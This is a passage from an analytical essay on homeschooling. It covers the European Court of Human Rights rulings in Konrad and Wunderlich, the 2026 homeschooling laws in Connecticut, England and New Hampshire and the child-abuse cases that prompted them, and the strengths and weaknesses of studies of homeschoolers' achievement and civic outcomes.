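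Fritz and Marianna Konrad, a Christian couple in Baden-Württemberg, wanted to teach their two children at home. They objected to sex education, stories about witches and dwarfs, and violence among pupils. The authorities refused an exemption, and the German courts upheld the refusal. In 2003 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the public has a legitimate interest in preventing "parallel societies" based on separate religious or philosophical convictions. In its view, integration requires the majority not to exclude minorities and minorities not to shut themselves off.

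In *Konrad v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights dismissed the family's complaint as "manifestly ill-founded", without a full hearing on the merits. The First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights says that nobody may be denied the right to education and that the state must respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in its teaching. The judges read the second guarantee as subordinate to the first, so parents may not use their convictions to refuse a child's education. They accepted the German view that education includes learning to live among people who think differently, and that parents cannot teach this as well at home. They also noted that the Konrads could still teach their faith after school and at weekends.

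The ruling depends on the claim that homeschooled children grow up in separate societies. The judges found the German courts' reasoning reasonable without asking for evidence of this. Merry and Karsten's doubts about whether common schooling makes a society more cohesive therefore apply to the German ban as well. Germany could reply that the ban is meant to prevent such separation, in which case the lack of a visible problem proves little. That reply is hard to refute, and it would justify a ban in any country.

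*Wunderlich v. Germany* (2019) concerned what officials may do when parents persistently refuse to send their children to school. Dirk and Petra Wunderlich, who lived in Hesse, kept their four children out of school despite fines. In 2012 a family court transferred part of their parental authority, the right to decide where the children lived and how they were schooled, to the youth office. Officials took the children from the home in August 2013 and returned them three weeks later, after the parents had agreed to school attendance and an assessment had found the children's knowledge acceptable.

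The parents claimed that officials had violated their right to family life, but the Strasbourg judges unanimously disagreed. They found that officials had reason to believe the children had almost no contact with anyone outside the family, that milder measures had failed, and that the separation lasted no longer than necessary. The judges did not hold the good result of the assessment against the officials, because they had not known it beforehand and the parents had prevented them from finding out. This reasoning could justify a brief investigation in a country where homeschooling is legal. It is a less convincing defense of taking children from their home for three weeks, since officials could perhaps have ordered an assessment while the children stayed with their parents. The judges did not hold that a country must remove children in such a case, or that homeschooling by itself endangers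 a child.

The same Convention applies in countries that let parents teach at home. Austria requires education but not school attendance, so parents can teach at home if they notify the authorities and the child takes an examination each year. France accepted a declaration from parents until 2022, when it began to require permission. The European Court of Human Rights can accept all these systems because it gives each country a "margin of appreciation", or room to decide how to meet a Convention duty. The margin is wider where European countries disagree, and the judges in *Konrad* found no common European position on homeschooling. The wide margin also lets countries regulate homeschooling moderately. In a British case in 1984, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, ruled against parents who objected to the authorities assessing their home-taught children.

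Neighboring countries can therefore have opposite rules that are both lawful. Neither *Konrad* nor Austria's freedom to permit homeschooling settles whether it harms children. American rulings have a similar limit. Croskey wrote that whether California should permit homeschooling was a question for the legislature, and Burger wrote in *Yoder* that courts "are not school boards or legislatures".

Judges also depend on the evidence the parties bring them. In *Yoder*, Burger found no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members and dismissed as speculative the worry that those who left would be unprepared. White saw evidence in the same record that many children left the faith when they came of age. Wisconsin had not contested the experts' testimony, so the case never established how those who left fared outside the community. A legislature deciding whether to require a register or a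 yearly test would need such evidence about homeschooled children generally, which a lawsuit over three families was unlikely to supply.

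## Child-protection cases and the registration laws they led to

In 2026 Connecticut and England both passed laws that will make many homeschooling families report to the authorities. The pressure for these laws came more from cases of abuse than from doubts about parents' teaching. Typically an adult had taken a child out of school, said the child would learn at home, and harmed the child where no teacher could notice. That summer New Hampshire instead dropped most of the requirements it had imposed since 1990.

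### The cases that moved Connecticut

Early in 2025 the public learned of a man in Waterbury, Connecticut, whose stepmother had allegedly held him captive for two decades. His family had withdrawn him from public school when he was about 11, according to the news site CT Mirror. On May 5 Connecticut's Office of the Child Advocate, which monitors how the state protects children, published a report on how parents could use such withdrawals to hide abuse. The office looked at 774 children whose parents had withdrawn them between 2021 and 2024 to homeschool them. About a quarter lived in families with at least one report of abuse or neglect that the state's Department of Children and Families had judged worth pursuing.

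The Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, attacks the report in *The State's War on Homeschooling Rests on Bad Data* and repeats its statewide totals. Parents withdrew 5,102 children for homeschooling between July 2021 and June 2024, and 1,547 of them were between 7 and 11. The office probably examined a sample of half that age group, since 774 is half of 1,547, rounded up. If so, its figure does not cover teenagers. The figure also leaves out children whose parents never enrolled them in a public school.

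The office had studied the problem once before, after a Hartford teenager died in February 2017. CT Mirror later reported that his parents had taken his sister out of school to homeschool her. The office found that in six school districts over three academic years, 36 percent of the children withdrawn for homeschooling lived in families with at least one earlier report that DCF had accepted (CT Mirror, 2018). The state education department had advised districts to follow withdrawn children's progress, for example by reviewing a portfolio of their work, but none of the six had a procedure for doing so.

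Christina Ghio, the acting Child Advocate in 2025, said that parents in the abuse cases had no plan to homeschool and withdrew their children "to avoid the scrutiny" of others. She recommended that every year homeschooling families document their child's enrollment and have the child's progress independently evaluated. Thousands of people gathered at the state Capitol that May. Homeschooling parents said legislators were scapegoating them for the failures of the police and DCF.

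In October 2025 police in New Britain found the remains of 11-year-old Jacqueline "Mimi" Torres-García, whose mother had withdrawn her from school the year before to homeschool her. When a bill came before the legislature in March 2026, the Center for Children's Advocacy (2026) cited her case in support of it, along with those of the Waterbury man and a boy whom police had found living in a locked room. The hearing lasted nearly 19 hours. According to the Home School Legal Defense Association (HSLDA), which opposed the bill, more than 3,000 people also sent written testimony, and most opinions were against the bill.

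### Sara Sharif and the safeguarding reviews

The best-known English case is Sara Sharif, a ten-year-old whose father and stepmother removed her from school in April 2023, supposedly to educate her at home. She died that August, and in December 2024 a jury convicted them both of murder. A local safeguarding review published in November 2025 recommended more occasions for officials to see home-educated children or talk to parents considering home education.

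The Department for Education cites the case in its impact assessment for the new Act, along with figures from the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, a national body that examines cases where a child has died or been seriously harmed. Between April 2023 and March 2024 the panel received 330 notifications and rapid reviews of serious incidents. Ten percent of the children were "not in school or receiving home education", and 5 percent were receiving no education at all. The first figure is ambiguously worded, but it seems to combine home-educated children with others who were out of school.

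In May 2024 the panel published a closer study of 27 incidents involving 41 school-age children. Of these children, 29 appear to have been home-educated and six to have been missing education. The panel had no data on the other six. Children's services knew of only 17 of the 41 when the incident happened.

In Wales, reviewers in Pembrokeshire have examined the deaths of two home-educated children, Dylan Seabridge and a child who died in early 2024. In January 2026 the regional safeguarding board told the Welsh government that it wanted Wales to join the new system, and repeated its earlier finding that the law did not ensure that home-educated children were "seen and heard".

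### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

Legislators could reasonably want to know whether homeschooled children are at greater risk of abuse than children in school. To find out, someone would have to compare the share of homeschooled children who are abused with the share of schoolchildren who are.

A state cannot tell whether homeschooled children die from abuse at a higher rate than schoolchildren unless it knows how many children are homeschooled. Suppose it records five such deaths among homeschooled children in ten years, and the rate among schoolchildren is 3 per 100,000 a year. If 10,000 children were homeschooled throughout that time, their rate is 5 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate for schoolchildren. If 25,000 were, it is 2, which is lower. Connecticut had no count of its homeschooled children, since its figure of 5,102 covers only withdrawals over three years.

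England counts its home-educated children, but local authorities think the count is too low, which would make any rate calculated from it too high. Directors of children's services reported 36,500 home-educated children in 2016, and the government reported 126,000 in 2025. The two surveys used different methods, but if home education has roughly tripled, the number of terrible cases would roughly triple too, even if home education had become no more dangerous. The panel's 10 percent can't be compared with the 1.5 percent of English children in home education, because the 10 percent probably includes children who were out of school for other reasons. The study of 41 children was about home education from the start, so its large share of home-educated children reflects how the panel chose the cases.

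It is also unclear which children on the list of cases should count as homeschooled. The Waterbury man's family allegedly locked him up and taught him little or nothing. A parent who does teach at home could argue that he was a prisoner, and that his case belongs in the statistics on abuse but not on homeschooling. An official could reply that he left school by the same route as children who are taught at home, which is why nobody came looking for him. Both are right, and with so few cases the choice could change the rate considerably.

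The Connecticut finding that a quarter of withdrawn children had a family history with DCF also lacks a comparison. CT Mirror points out that the state does not keep equivalent data on public school families. If a quarter of them have such a history too, the withdrawn children are not unusual. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret. Teachers report many suspicions, so a child who has attended school has had more chances to be reported than one who never enrolled. Some parents may withdraw a child after a report to hide abuse, but innocent parents may also leave a school that reported them. DCF also often accepts reports that it cannot later confirm. Connecticut Public's *DCF says it learns from child deaths in CT* (2026) describes one household where the agency had accepted 15 reports and substantiated three.

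The same records partly support homeschooling parents who blame DCF. They cover all Connecticut children, whether or not they were homeschooled, who died or nearly died between January 2025 and May 2026 after suspected abuse or neglect. There were 62 deaths and 17 near deaths, and in 29 of these 79 cases DCF had received earlier reports about the household. One 16-year-old boy died of an overdose after 62 accepted reports.

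A list of cases can show how abuse escaped notice, but not how many parents have hidden it this way. One case is enough to show that a parent could withdraw a child without anyone checking afterwards, and the lack of any follow-up procedure in six districts explains why. Not knowing the number of parents matters little if the remedy is a form that takes ten minutes to fill in, but it matters a great deal if every family would have to ask permission.

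### What the English Act requires

The English Act requires a register of all home-educated children and, in a few cases, permission to home-educate. The registers in England and Wales will cover children of compulsory school age who are not at school full-time, including those who split the week between school and home. Parents must supply the child's name, date of birth and address, and estimate how much teaching the child receives from a parent and from other people. Tutors and other outside teachers who teach a child without a parent present for more than a set amount of time must provide information if the authority asks. Authorities must advise families on request, including on public examinations, and hold a forum with them twice a year.

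If a parent refuses to provide information for the register, the authority may treat the refusal as a reason to conclude that the child does not appear to be receiving a suitable education. It then asks for evidence, and if the parent provides none, it must usually issue a school attendance order naming a school the child must attend. The Act sets deadlines for this process and keeps the order in force if a parent enrolls the child and then withdraws her. It raises the maximum fine for disobeying the order from £1,000 to £2,500, with imprisonment also possible.

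Parents need the authority's consent to withdraw a child from school if officials are conducting a formal inquiry into suspected significant harm to the child, if the child has been on a child protection plan at any time in the last five years, or if the authority placed the child in a special school. In each case, the authority must decide whether home education would be suitable and in the child's best interests. If a child in either of the first two cases is already learning at home, the authority can order the child to attend school.

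The consent rule would miss many children like those in the panel's study. Children's services did not know of 24 of the 41, and a family without a record does not need consent. For these families the Act relies on the register and on a duty to consider the child's home and other places of learning when the child is first registered. Ministers must also run a pilot in which parents have to attend a meeting before they withdraw a child from school. The pilot may cover at most 30 percent of authorities in each country and must last between two and five years. Officials at the meeting will ask about the parents' reasons and plans and about the child's welfare. If such a meeting had taken place in Surrey in April 2023, Sara Sharif's father could have lied, but an official would have had a chance to ask about her.

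Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2026, the official copy of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* marked section 41, on government guidance about the registers and attendance orders, as "prospective", meaning ministers had not yet brought it into force. The registers also need regulations, and the department plans to consult parents, local authorities and tutors before making them.

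### What Connecticut enacted

The committee version of Connecticut's House Bill 5468 would have required parents to show that their child was being educated, for example by submitting a portfolio or having the child take the state's examination. The House removed this requirement in April 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill by 22 votes to 14 in early May, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 26. The law therefore does not include the yearly independent evaluation that the Child Advocate proposed.

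The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Provision of Parent-Managed Learning* (2026) places its main safeguard at the point when a parent takes a child out of public school. From July 2027, the parent must go to the district office and sign a withdrawal form. Within two business days, the superintendent must ask the Department of Children and Families (DCF) about every adult who lives with the child. If any of them is on the state's registry of people found to have abused or neglected a child, or is under investigation for it, the child stays enrolled. The superintendent has five more business days to tell the parent the result and, if it is a refusal, explain why and how to challenge DCF's findings.

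A year later, parents will also have to file a form each October indicating whether their child will attend a public school, attend a private school or learn at home. If a family fails to file, the district must try to reach the parent three times and then notify the state education department. The requirement "effectively grandfathers" most children who start homeschooling before the 2028–29 school year (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026), because parents must file only for a child who is newly old enough for kindergarten, has moved to another district, has left a private school or had a form the previous year. Districts will report how many homeschooled children have forms, which will start to give Connecticut the count it lacked, but that count could remain incomplete until about 2040, when the youngest exempt children turn 18.

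Both sides have described the law too broadly. HSLDA (2026) condemned "mandatory background checks for all families intending to homeschool", although a child who has never attended a public school does not trigger one. In a later summary, HSLDA wrote that families would have no way to appeal, but its FAQ on the same page mentions the right to information about challenging the findings. In its July statement, it complained of a 14-day wait, but the two deadlines for the records check add up to seven business days. The 14 days in the Act are the time a family has to file a form after moving. Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026), who supported the bill, announced that parents would notify their district annually, without mentioning that most current homeschoolers would be exempt.

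HSLDA has stronger objections. A grandmother or lodger on the registry can prevent a withdrawal even without having any part in the child's education. A name stays on the registry indefinitely unless the person successfully petitions to remove it, and HSLDA says that the standard of proof for an entry is low and that many entries are overturned when challenged. An unfounded allegation can also delay a withdrawal for as long as the investigation lasts, which would be hard on a child who is leaving school because of bullying.

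James Mason, HSLDA's president, also told the Washington Examiner in May that the bill would not have prevented the abuse cases. He may be right about some of them. The records check stops a withdrawal only if an adult in the household already has a record or is under investigation. The parent signs the withdrawal form in person, but nobody has to see the child then or later. The parent can file the annual form online, so someone holding a child captive could file it every October for years. An annual evaluation by an outsider would have been harder to get around, which is the best argument for the version the House rejected.

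### The complaint to the federal government

In June 2026, HSLDA submitted a complaint to the U.S. Department of Education, arguing that the records check violates the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which restricts what schools may disclose about pupils without a parent's consent. In its July announcement, HSLDA gave two reasons for complaining to the department instead of suing. The Supreme Court has held that families cannot sue under FERPA themselves, and no family yet has an injury to bring to court because the withdrawal rules do not begin until July 2027.

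HSLDA argues that schools would be sharing protected information, such as names and addresses, to screen families for child protection, whereas FERPA allows disclosure to education officials for audits and evaluations. It also argues that FERPA's exception for child-welfare agencies covers only children for whom the agency is already legally responsible.

Connecticut's legislators evidently expected this. The Act declares DCF a "state educational authority" under FERPA for the purposes of the check. Federal law determines whether DCF qualifies, and it is doubtful that the label alone is enough. The Act also lets DCF receive the educational records of any child whose parent signs a withdrawal form. HSLDA's case is strongest against this provision, because looking up the adults in a registry does not require a child's grades. The legislature could probably weaken that case by limiting what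 schools send.

If the department accepts the complaint, it will investigate, and Connecticut could in theory lose federal education money. As of July, HSLDA was still considering constitutional claims, including religious ones based on *Yoder* and *Mahmoud*, and no court had ruled on the Act. *Mahmoud* seems as weak a basis for challenging the Act as it would be for challenging a simple register. A parent whose child must stay in school because of a lodger's record would have a more promising claim under the general liberty recognized in *Pierce*.

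### New Hampshire removes its rules

Since 1990, New Hampshire parents had had to notify an official or a participating private school when they began homeschooling, keep records of the materials they used, and have their child evaluated every year. House Bill 1268 ended most of these requirements. The House approved the bill by 174 votes to 166 and the Senate's version by 178 to 170. Governor Kelly Ayotte signed it on July 10, 2026, and the homeschooling provisions apply from July 1.

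News reports and advocates described notice in New Hampshire as optional, which is almost accurate. New Hampshire General Court's *Home Education*, the amended statute, still requires a declaration with the child's name, birth date and address when a parent withdraws a child from public school or wants to use its programs. Connecticut's new check also begins at withdrawal, and the superintendent has two days to contact DCF. New Hampshire officials, by contrast, may not pass the information to any other agency without the parent's written consent. They may set their own policies on homeschooled children only for the use of public school courses and programs.

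Kristin Noble, the Republican who sponsored the bill, said the law should assume "that parents do the right thing by their children" (DeWitt, 2026, *Bill advances to ease regulations on New Hampshire home education*). At the Senate hearing she called directing a child's education a natural right, and that description is now in the statute. This resembles Moschella's view, although she would let officials step in when parents neglect a child. Noble also had a more practical reason. Some families use New Hampshire's education savings accounts to pay for learning at home, and other homeschoolers feared that rules attached to that money would eventually apply to them. The law now treats the two groups separately.

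Muriel Hall, a Democrat, asked whether a family that kept its children at home and taught them nothing would still count as a welfare concern. Noble answered that parents would still have to educate their children, but that the state could not treat homeschooling itself as neglect. The statute's text supports her answer, but it also presumes that a home education program meets the legal duty to educate, and it bars officials in child-protection proceedings from counting missing records or evaluations against a family. An official who suspects that a child is learning nothing would therefore have to prove it without the documents that used to be the easiest evidence.

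Some homeschoolers had doubts about the bill for nearly the opposite reason. Amanda Weeden, a founding member of the group Granite State Home Educators, welcomed less paperwork but called removing notification "a disaster" unless parents had another legally recognized proof, according to the Concord Monitor's *Proposed legislation would eliminate nearly all home education requirements* (2026). Previously, a parent accused of truancy could show the official acknowledgment. Without it, she might have to prove compliance by opening her home or lessons to inspection. After the bill passed, the group's *NH Home Ed Law Rewritten* called it a "mixed bag" and advised parents to keep records anyway and sign a notarized declaration when they start. Doris Hohensee, who homeschooled six children from the 1980s on, thought that such people had become too used to official certificates and that the law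 now presumed parents innocent for the first time.

The bill also makes it less likely that New Hampshire will count its homeschooled children. State officials did not know the total, because few families reported when they finished homeschooling, but they did know that about 3,000 children started each year. Officials will now be told only about children who leave public schools or want to use public school programs. If a case like the one in Waterbury came to light in New Hampshire, legislators would have even less data to compare it with than Connecticut's did.

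### Safety, teaching and values

Connecticut's new rules are almost entirely about safety. Neither the registry check nor the annual form assesses how well a parent teaches. Parents must still teach reading, writing, spelling, grammar, geography, arithmetic, American history and citizenship, but no one checks whether the child has learned them. The Act also removes a phrase from the old law that required parents to be "able to show" that their child was receiving instruction equivalent to a public school's. This makes the Act, which its opponents call a sweeping restriction, more lenient than the old law on whether parents must prove that their child is learning.

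In England's Act, the consent rule for children with a protection history is about safety, while the rule for special schools is mostly about whether parents can meet a child's needs. Attendance orders can serve either purpose. An authority can already judge whether an education suits a child's age, ability, aptitude and any special needs. The department counted about 34,700 children missing education in October 2025, and 9 percent of them, or roughly 3,100, were included because their home education was unsuitable. That is a small number compared with the 126,000 children in home education, but authorities can assess only the families they know about. New Hampshire's amended chapter on home education lists no subjects and provides for no assessment of learning.

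None of the three laws requires anything like the exposure to values other than the parents' own that Reich proposes. Connecticut's citizenship requirement covers the study of town, state and federal government, and a parent can meet it without endorsing any particular political view. The state also retains an old duty to bring children up in "some lawful and honest employment", the closest its law comes to prescribing a way of life. In England, parents may still choose the content and methods of their teaching.

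Officials' own values could still affect decisions under England's consent rule, because officials must decide what is in a child's best interests and, as Reich pointed out, people disagree about what that means. An official who thinks a religious community is too closed might refuse consent to parents of a special school pupil for that reason, and call it a judgment about welfare. The government could reduce this risk by specifying in its guidance which considerations count. Local authorities will have to take that guidance into account once section 41 is in force.

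## What surveys and test scores show about homeschooled children

None of the three laws passed in 2026 requires homeschooled children to take a test, so legislators have to rely on research to know how much these children learn. *Homeschooling: An Updated Comprehensive Survey of the Research* (Kunzman and Gaither, 2020) analyzed more than 2,000 English-language texts and found that the great majority were qualitative studies of small groups that were easy to reach. The remaining surveys and test data are more useful, but they cover the philosophers' claims unevenly. Researchers have often measured basic skills, sometimes volunteering and tolerance, and hardly ever autonomy.

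### Scores that parents chose to send in

The most famous numbers come from Brian Ray, whose National Home Education Research Institute (NHERI) publishes research and argues for parents' freedom. According to Kunzman and Gaither, he produced five large studies between 1990 and 2010 under HSLDA's sponsorship. He recruited homeschooling parents, promised that the research would support homeschooling advocacy, and asked for their children's standardized test scores. A parent had usually supervised the test at home. The children's averages were at or above the 80th percentile nationally on nearly every measure.

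Lawrence Rudner's 1999 study, which HSLDA commissioned, covered 20,760 children and had similar results, with averages mostly between the 70th and 80th percentiles. His scores came directly from a testing service at Bob Jones University, a fundamentalist Protestant institution, but parents had again given most of the tests. The families were whiter, richer, more religious and better educated than the country as a whole. Rudner warned that his study did not show that homeschooling was better than school, but people have cited it ever since as evidence that it is.

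These studies are open to selection bias, which arises when the people studied differ systematically from those the study is meant to describe. Suppose that 1,000 homeschooled children read as well as children in general, with an average at the 50th percentile. The upper half average 75 and the lower half 25. A researcher asks for volunteers, and 40 percent of the upper half take part but only 10 percent of the lower half. Her sample has 200 strong readers and 50 weak ones, whose average is (200 × 75 + 50 × 25) / 250 = 65. Even if everyone was honest, she would report that homeschooled children read much better than average.

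The example also shows the limits of the objection, because even if no family from the lower half had volunteered, the average would have been only 75. An average of 80 would also require that the best readers in the upper half volunteered more often than the rest, that parents were lenient about time limits, or that homeschooled children really do read better than average. Neither Ray nor his critics can tell from his data which of these happened.

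Ray and Pietersma (2026), in *An Overview of Research on Homeschool Students' Academic Achievement and Test Scores*, defend the studies. They say that few studies of schoolchildren use random samples, that homeschoolers are hard to reach, and that many researchers have controlled for income, race and parents' education. The last point is correct, but these controls don't remove the bias in the example. A mother whose child scored well may still be more willing to send the score to a researcher than a mother with the same degree and income whose child scored badly.

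Ray and Pietersma also count studies, and in 15 of 24, or 62 percent, homeschooled students did better than students in schools. They included studies that were peer-reviewed or used a representative sample, so a peer-reviewed study of volunteers could count. A chart in the same paper gives 66 percent, with no explanation for the difference. An older count by Ray, on NHERI's *Research Facts*, puts the figure at 78 percent of peer-reviewed studies. If most of the studies share a bias, counting them does not remove it. Ray and Pietersma say that research has not settled whether homeschooling causes the higher scores.

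Ray presented a newer national study in Madrid in January 2024. In *Reasons for Homeschooling and the Correlates of Home-Educated Students' Academic Achievement* (2025), Ray and Hoelzle called it preliminary and planned to publish it in journals by early 2026. In March 2026, Ray and Pietersma listed it as still in press.

### Scores with less room for choice

For years, Arkansas required every homeschooled child to take a test, so parents could not withhold poor scores. According to Kunzman and Gaither, these children averaged slightly above public school pupils in every subject except math, where they averaged slightly below. This advantage was much smaller than the one Ray found among volunteers, and the Arkansas comparison did not adjust for family background.

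In Alaska, families who join a state correspondence program must let their children take the state tests in return for public money. An analysis of nearly 11,000 of these children in 2012 found that, after allowing for family income, they did about as well as public school pupils in reading and worse in math. Ray and Pietersma object that children in a government program are not really homeschooled. The program does differ from independent homeschooling, so the results may not apply to families outside it.

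Selection can also lower the average for homeschoolers, because some parents withdraw children who are failing in school. One researcher concluded that families and schools in Kentucky were using homeschooling as a "dropout loophole" for at-risk children. Using the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a large federal survey, Sharon Green-Hennessy found that homeschooled adolescents were two to three times as likely as others to say they were behind their grade level. She suggested that some had fallen behind before they left school. Green-Hennessy's analysis included 1,094 homeschoolers, according to Hamlin, who doubts that they can judge their own grade level accurately.

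Clive Belfield studied about 6,000 homeschooled students who took the SAT, the main American college admission test, in 2001. He found no large gap in scores between types of school after allowing for family background. However, few homeschoolers take such tests, so his results describe those who were already planning on college. Another study found that 190 formerly homeschooled students earned higher college calculus grades than similar classmates, but homeschoolers whose parents could not teach them algebra are unlikely to have enrolled in calculus.

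Kunzman and Gaither tentatively conclude that homeschooling may slightly improve verbal skills and slightly weaken math. Ray and Pietersma call this conclusion baseless. They note that Basil Qaqish's study of 2,954 students, one of its main sources, found a very small math gap of about two questions out of 60 on a college entrance test. Yet they accept that homeschoolers might score lower in math than in reading once researchers control for background, and that parents may emphasize math less. The two sides disagree less about the scores than about whether homeschooling causes them.

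Ray and Pietersma make a better argument when they say that even a tie would be remarkable. If homeschooled children only matched other pupils after every adjustment, parents without teaching certificates would have achieved what public schools do with about $19,000 per child. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that parents are generally incompetent teachers. It doesn't answer Reich, who wants registration and testing to find the children who are not learning, because the average could be ordinary even if there were many such children.

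Homeschooling may widen the range of results. Belfield found that family background affected homeschoolers' scores more than other students' scores. A study that followed 110 homeschooled children found that their scores declined the longer they stayed at home, which its author attributed to their parents' relatively low level of education. Another team recruited homeschooled children and similar schoolchildren and tested them under the same conditions. Homeschooled children whose parents taught in a structured way did better than the schoolchildren, while those who learned without a set program did worse. Kunzman and Gaither think this design is the most promising one for researchers with small budgets, although it still depends on volunteers.

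### Adults who were homeschooled

Surveys of adults don't depend on who supervised a test, and they show how people's lives turned out. The most recent comes from Cardus, a research organization that favors private schooling and homeschooling. In October 2023, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative panel of 2,350 Americans for Cardus, all aged 24 to 39 and with at least a high school education. Of these, 181 had been homeschooled for a year or more. In *Diverse Outcomes for a Diverse Population*, Cheng and Watson (2025) divided them into three groups of about 60 by years of homeschooling, and adjusted for childhood poverty, race, sex, mother's education, a religious upbringing and several other differences.

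| Share of adults (%) | Never homeschooled | 1–2 years | 3–7 years | 8 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 46 | 45 | 29 | 27 |
| High school diploma at most | 27 | 36 | 47 | 41 |
| Says life often lacks direction | 37 | 38 | 59 | 39 |
| Volunteered in the past year | 27 | just over 33 | 23 | nearly 50 |
| Gave to charity in the past year | 42 | 50 | 31 | 58 |
| Definitely believes in God or a higher power | 41 | 56 | 61 | 72 |

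Separating homeschoolers by years spent at home matters because earlier studies mostly treated them as a single group. Adults homeschooled for one or two years were about as likely to have a degree as those who had always gone to school. Adults homeschooled for eight years or more were much less likely to have one, but they reported the highest life satisfaction and the fewest symptoms of depression and anxiety. Those homeschooled for three to seven years did worst on many measures. Cheng and Watson suggest that some of them may have moved in and out of school repeatedly, or moved because they were already struggling.

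Each group has only about 60 people, so a simple calculation gives the percentages a margin of error of 10 to 13 points either way. Compared with people who had never learned at home, the long-term homeschoolers' gap in degrees is hard to explain by chance, but the middle group's four-point gap in volunteering could easily be chance. Some figures depend on even fewer people. Cheng and Watson report that 54 percent of volunteers in the middle group had held a leadership position, against 28 percent of volunteers who had never learned at home. Only 23 percent of the middle group volunteered, so the 54 percent represents seven or eight people.

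Some of the gaps may also not be failures. Nearly two-thirds of long-term homeschoolers worked full-time, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had never learned at home. But the long-term homeschoolers were also more likely to be married and had more children on average, so some may have been at home with their children. Only 19 percent of them called money a very important value, while a third of people who had never learned at home did. A parent who homeschools to raise a devout and contented daughter might be satisfied with these results.

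Ray and Pietersma cite an earlier national sample of Ray's, in which 33 percent of formerly homeschooled adults had a bachelor's degree, 10 percent a master's and 2 percent a doctorate. If each person was counted only under their highest degree, 45 percent had at least a bachelor's, compared with an average of about 34 percent across the three Cardus groups. Both surveys aimed to be nationally representative, but their results differ by about 11 points. Different age ranges may explain part of the gap, since Cardus surveyed nobody over 39.

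More seriously, the Cardus sample leaves out everyone who did not finish high school, so the 181 could not include a woman whose parents taught her too little to earn a diploma. Cheng and Watson make no claim about cause because, for example, a child who left school after being bullied may carry the effects into adulthood wherever she studied afterwards.

### Tolerance, volunteering and company

Critics fear that homeschooling produces intolerant citizens and withdraws families from common life, and researchers can at least partly measure both. In 2014 Albert Cheng, who later wrote the Cardus report with Watson, studied tolerance among 304 students at a private Christian university. As Kunzman and Gaither describe the study, students named the social or political group whose beliefs they most opposed, then said whether its members should be free to make a public speech, run for office or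 hold a demonstration. Students who had been homeschooled were more willing to allow these things than students from public schools, and those homeschooled for more years were more tolerant. Race, sex, parents' education and family income all made more difference than the type of school.

Cheng's questions fit well with Macedo's political liberalism, which requires citizens to respect the rights of people they think are wrong. Judge Lively called a similar attitude civil tolerance. The homeschooled students met this standard better than their classmates did. Gutmann also requires citizens to listen to opponents and give reasons that those opponents could accept. A student could fall short of her standard by supporting a rival's right to speak without wanting to hear the speech. Kunzman and Gaither also think that Cheng's questions set a low standard.

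The sample is the bigger problem, because these students had all gone on to a university, where they met people their parents had not selected. Hannah, the imaginary girl who has met only one way of life, may never do that. The public school graduates were unusual too, because they had chosen a Christian university. Cheng's result is good evidence against the assumption that religious homeschooling generally makes people intolerant, but weak evidence about the most isolated families, who worry Bartholet most.

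Studies of volunteering contradict one another. Ray found that formerly homeschooled adults volunteered much more than other Americans, but he had asked them to help demonstrate that homeschooling works. Hill and den Dulk used the National Study of Youth and Religion, which followed a random sample of adolescents into adulthood, and found that homeschoolers were about half as likely to volunteer as public school students. Hamlin reports that 2 percent of their sample of 1,717 people were homeschooled, or about 34 people, so the finding is much less certain than the size of the survey suggests. In the Cardus survey, both short-term and long-term homeschoolers volunteered more than people who had never been homeschooled.

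Among volunteers in the Cardus survey, 42 percent of long-term homeschoolers had helped a religious organization other than their own congregation, compared with 19 percent of those who had never been homeschooled. Glanzer, who values churches and associations as a check on the state, could count this as civic participation. It would do little to reassure Lubienski, who worries that homeschooling families withdraw their effort from public schools. Cheng and Watson point out that the survey did not cover voting, knowledge of government or tolerance.

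The best source on community activity among children still at home is the federal household survey, which had a random sample of 14,075 in 2016. In it, 61 percent of homeschooling parents said that their child took part in activities with other homeschooled children. They also reported more recent family activity than other parents did in 12 of the 13 kinds the survey asked about, and about the same for bookstore visits. A separate analysis found that nearly 40 percent of homeschooling households offered no teaching in music, the arts or foreign languages, though their cultural outings may have made up for some of this.

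This is reasonable evidence that most homeschooled children do not spend their days shut in the house, and it agrees with what parents told Dill and Elliot in interviews. But the parents in the federal survey were also describing their own conduct, and only 61 percent of homeschooling respondents completed the whole survey. Outings with parents and other homeschoolers are also not quite what Reich wants, which is for children to meet people and ideas their parents did not choose.

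Green-Hennessy found that strongly religious homeschooled adolescents were 60 percent less likely to be isolated than equally religious adolescents in school, although for about a fifth of them church was the only organized activity. Less religious homeschoolers were two and a half times as likely as their counterparts in school to have no organized activity, and more than 15 percent reported substance abuse, compared with 3 percent of the strongly religious homeschoolers. Sarajlic and Bartholet direct much of their concern at conservative Christian families, but if these figures are right, officials looking for lonely or troubled teenagers should not begin with the most devout households.

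### Strict states and lax ones

These findings don't show whether regulation helps. To learn that, researchers would have to compare homeschooled children in strict and lax states, or in one state before and after its law changed. Kunzman and Gaither report that, in the limited data available, the strictness of state laws has a weak relationship or none with homeschoolers' test scores, the number of homeschoolers, or anything else researchers have studied. Ray and Pietersma emphasize that no body of evidence shows that more government control benefits children.

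Advocates have taken this research to lawmakers. In 2008 Brian Ray and Bruce Eagleson found no correlation between state regulation of homeschooling and the SAT scores of 6,170 students who had identified themselves as homeschooled in 2001. The North Dakota Home School Association (2008) sent their article to a legislative committee with a letter asking for a looser law as the first of three steps toward no regulation.

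The SAT is a poor measure of whether regulation works, because the students who take it would probably have done well under either strict or lax laws. A strict state might find a twelve-year-old who cannot read and have a tutor bring her up to a basic standard, while a similar girl in a lax state never learns. Neither is likely to take the SAT, so the strict state's success would not appear in the data.

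In an earlier study of younger children, Ray sorted states into three levels of regulation. In low-regulation states, parents did not have to contact the state. In moderate-regulation states, they had to send in a notice, test scores or an evaluation. High-regulation states added further requirements, such as curriculum approval or home visits. He found no significant difference in scores between the levels, but he again relied on volunteers, and families that were failing their children had no more reason to volunteer in strict states than in lax ones. His middle level also combined notification with testing, so the study cannot test Reich's separate arguments for a register and for a yearly test.

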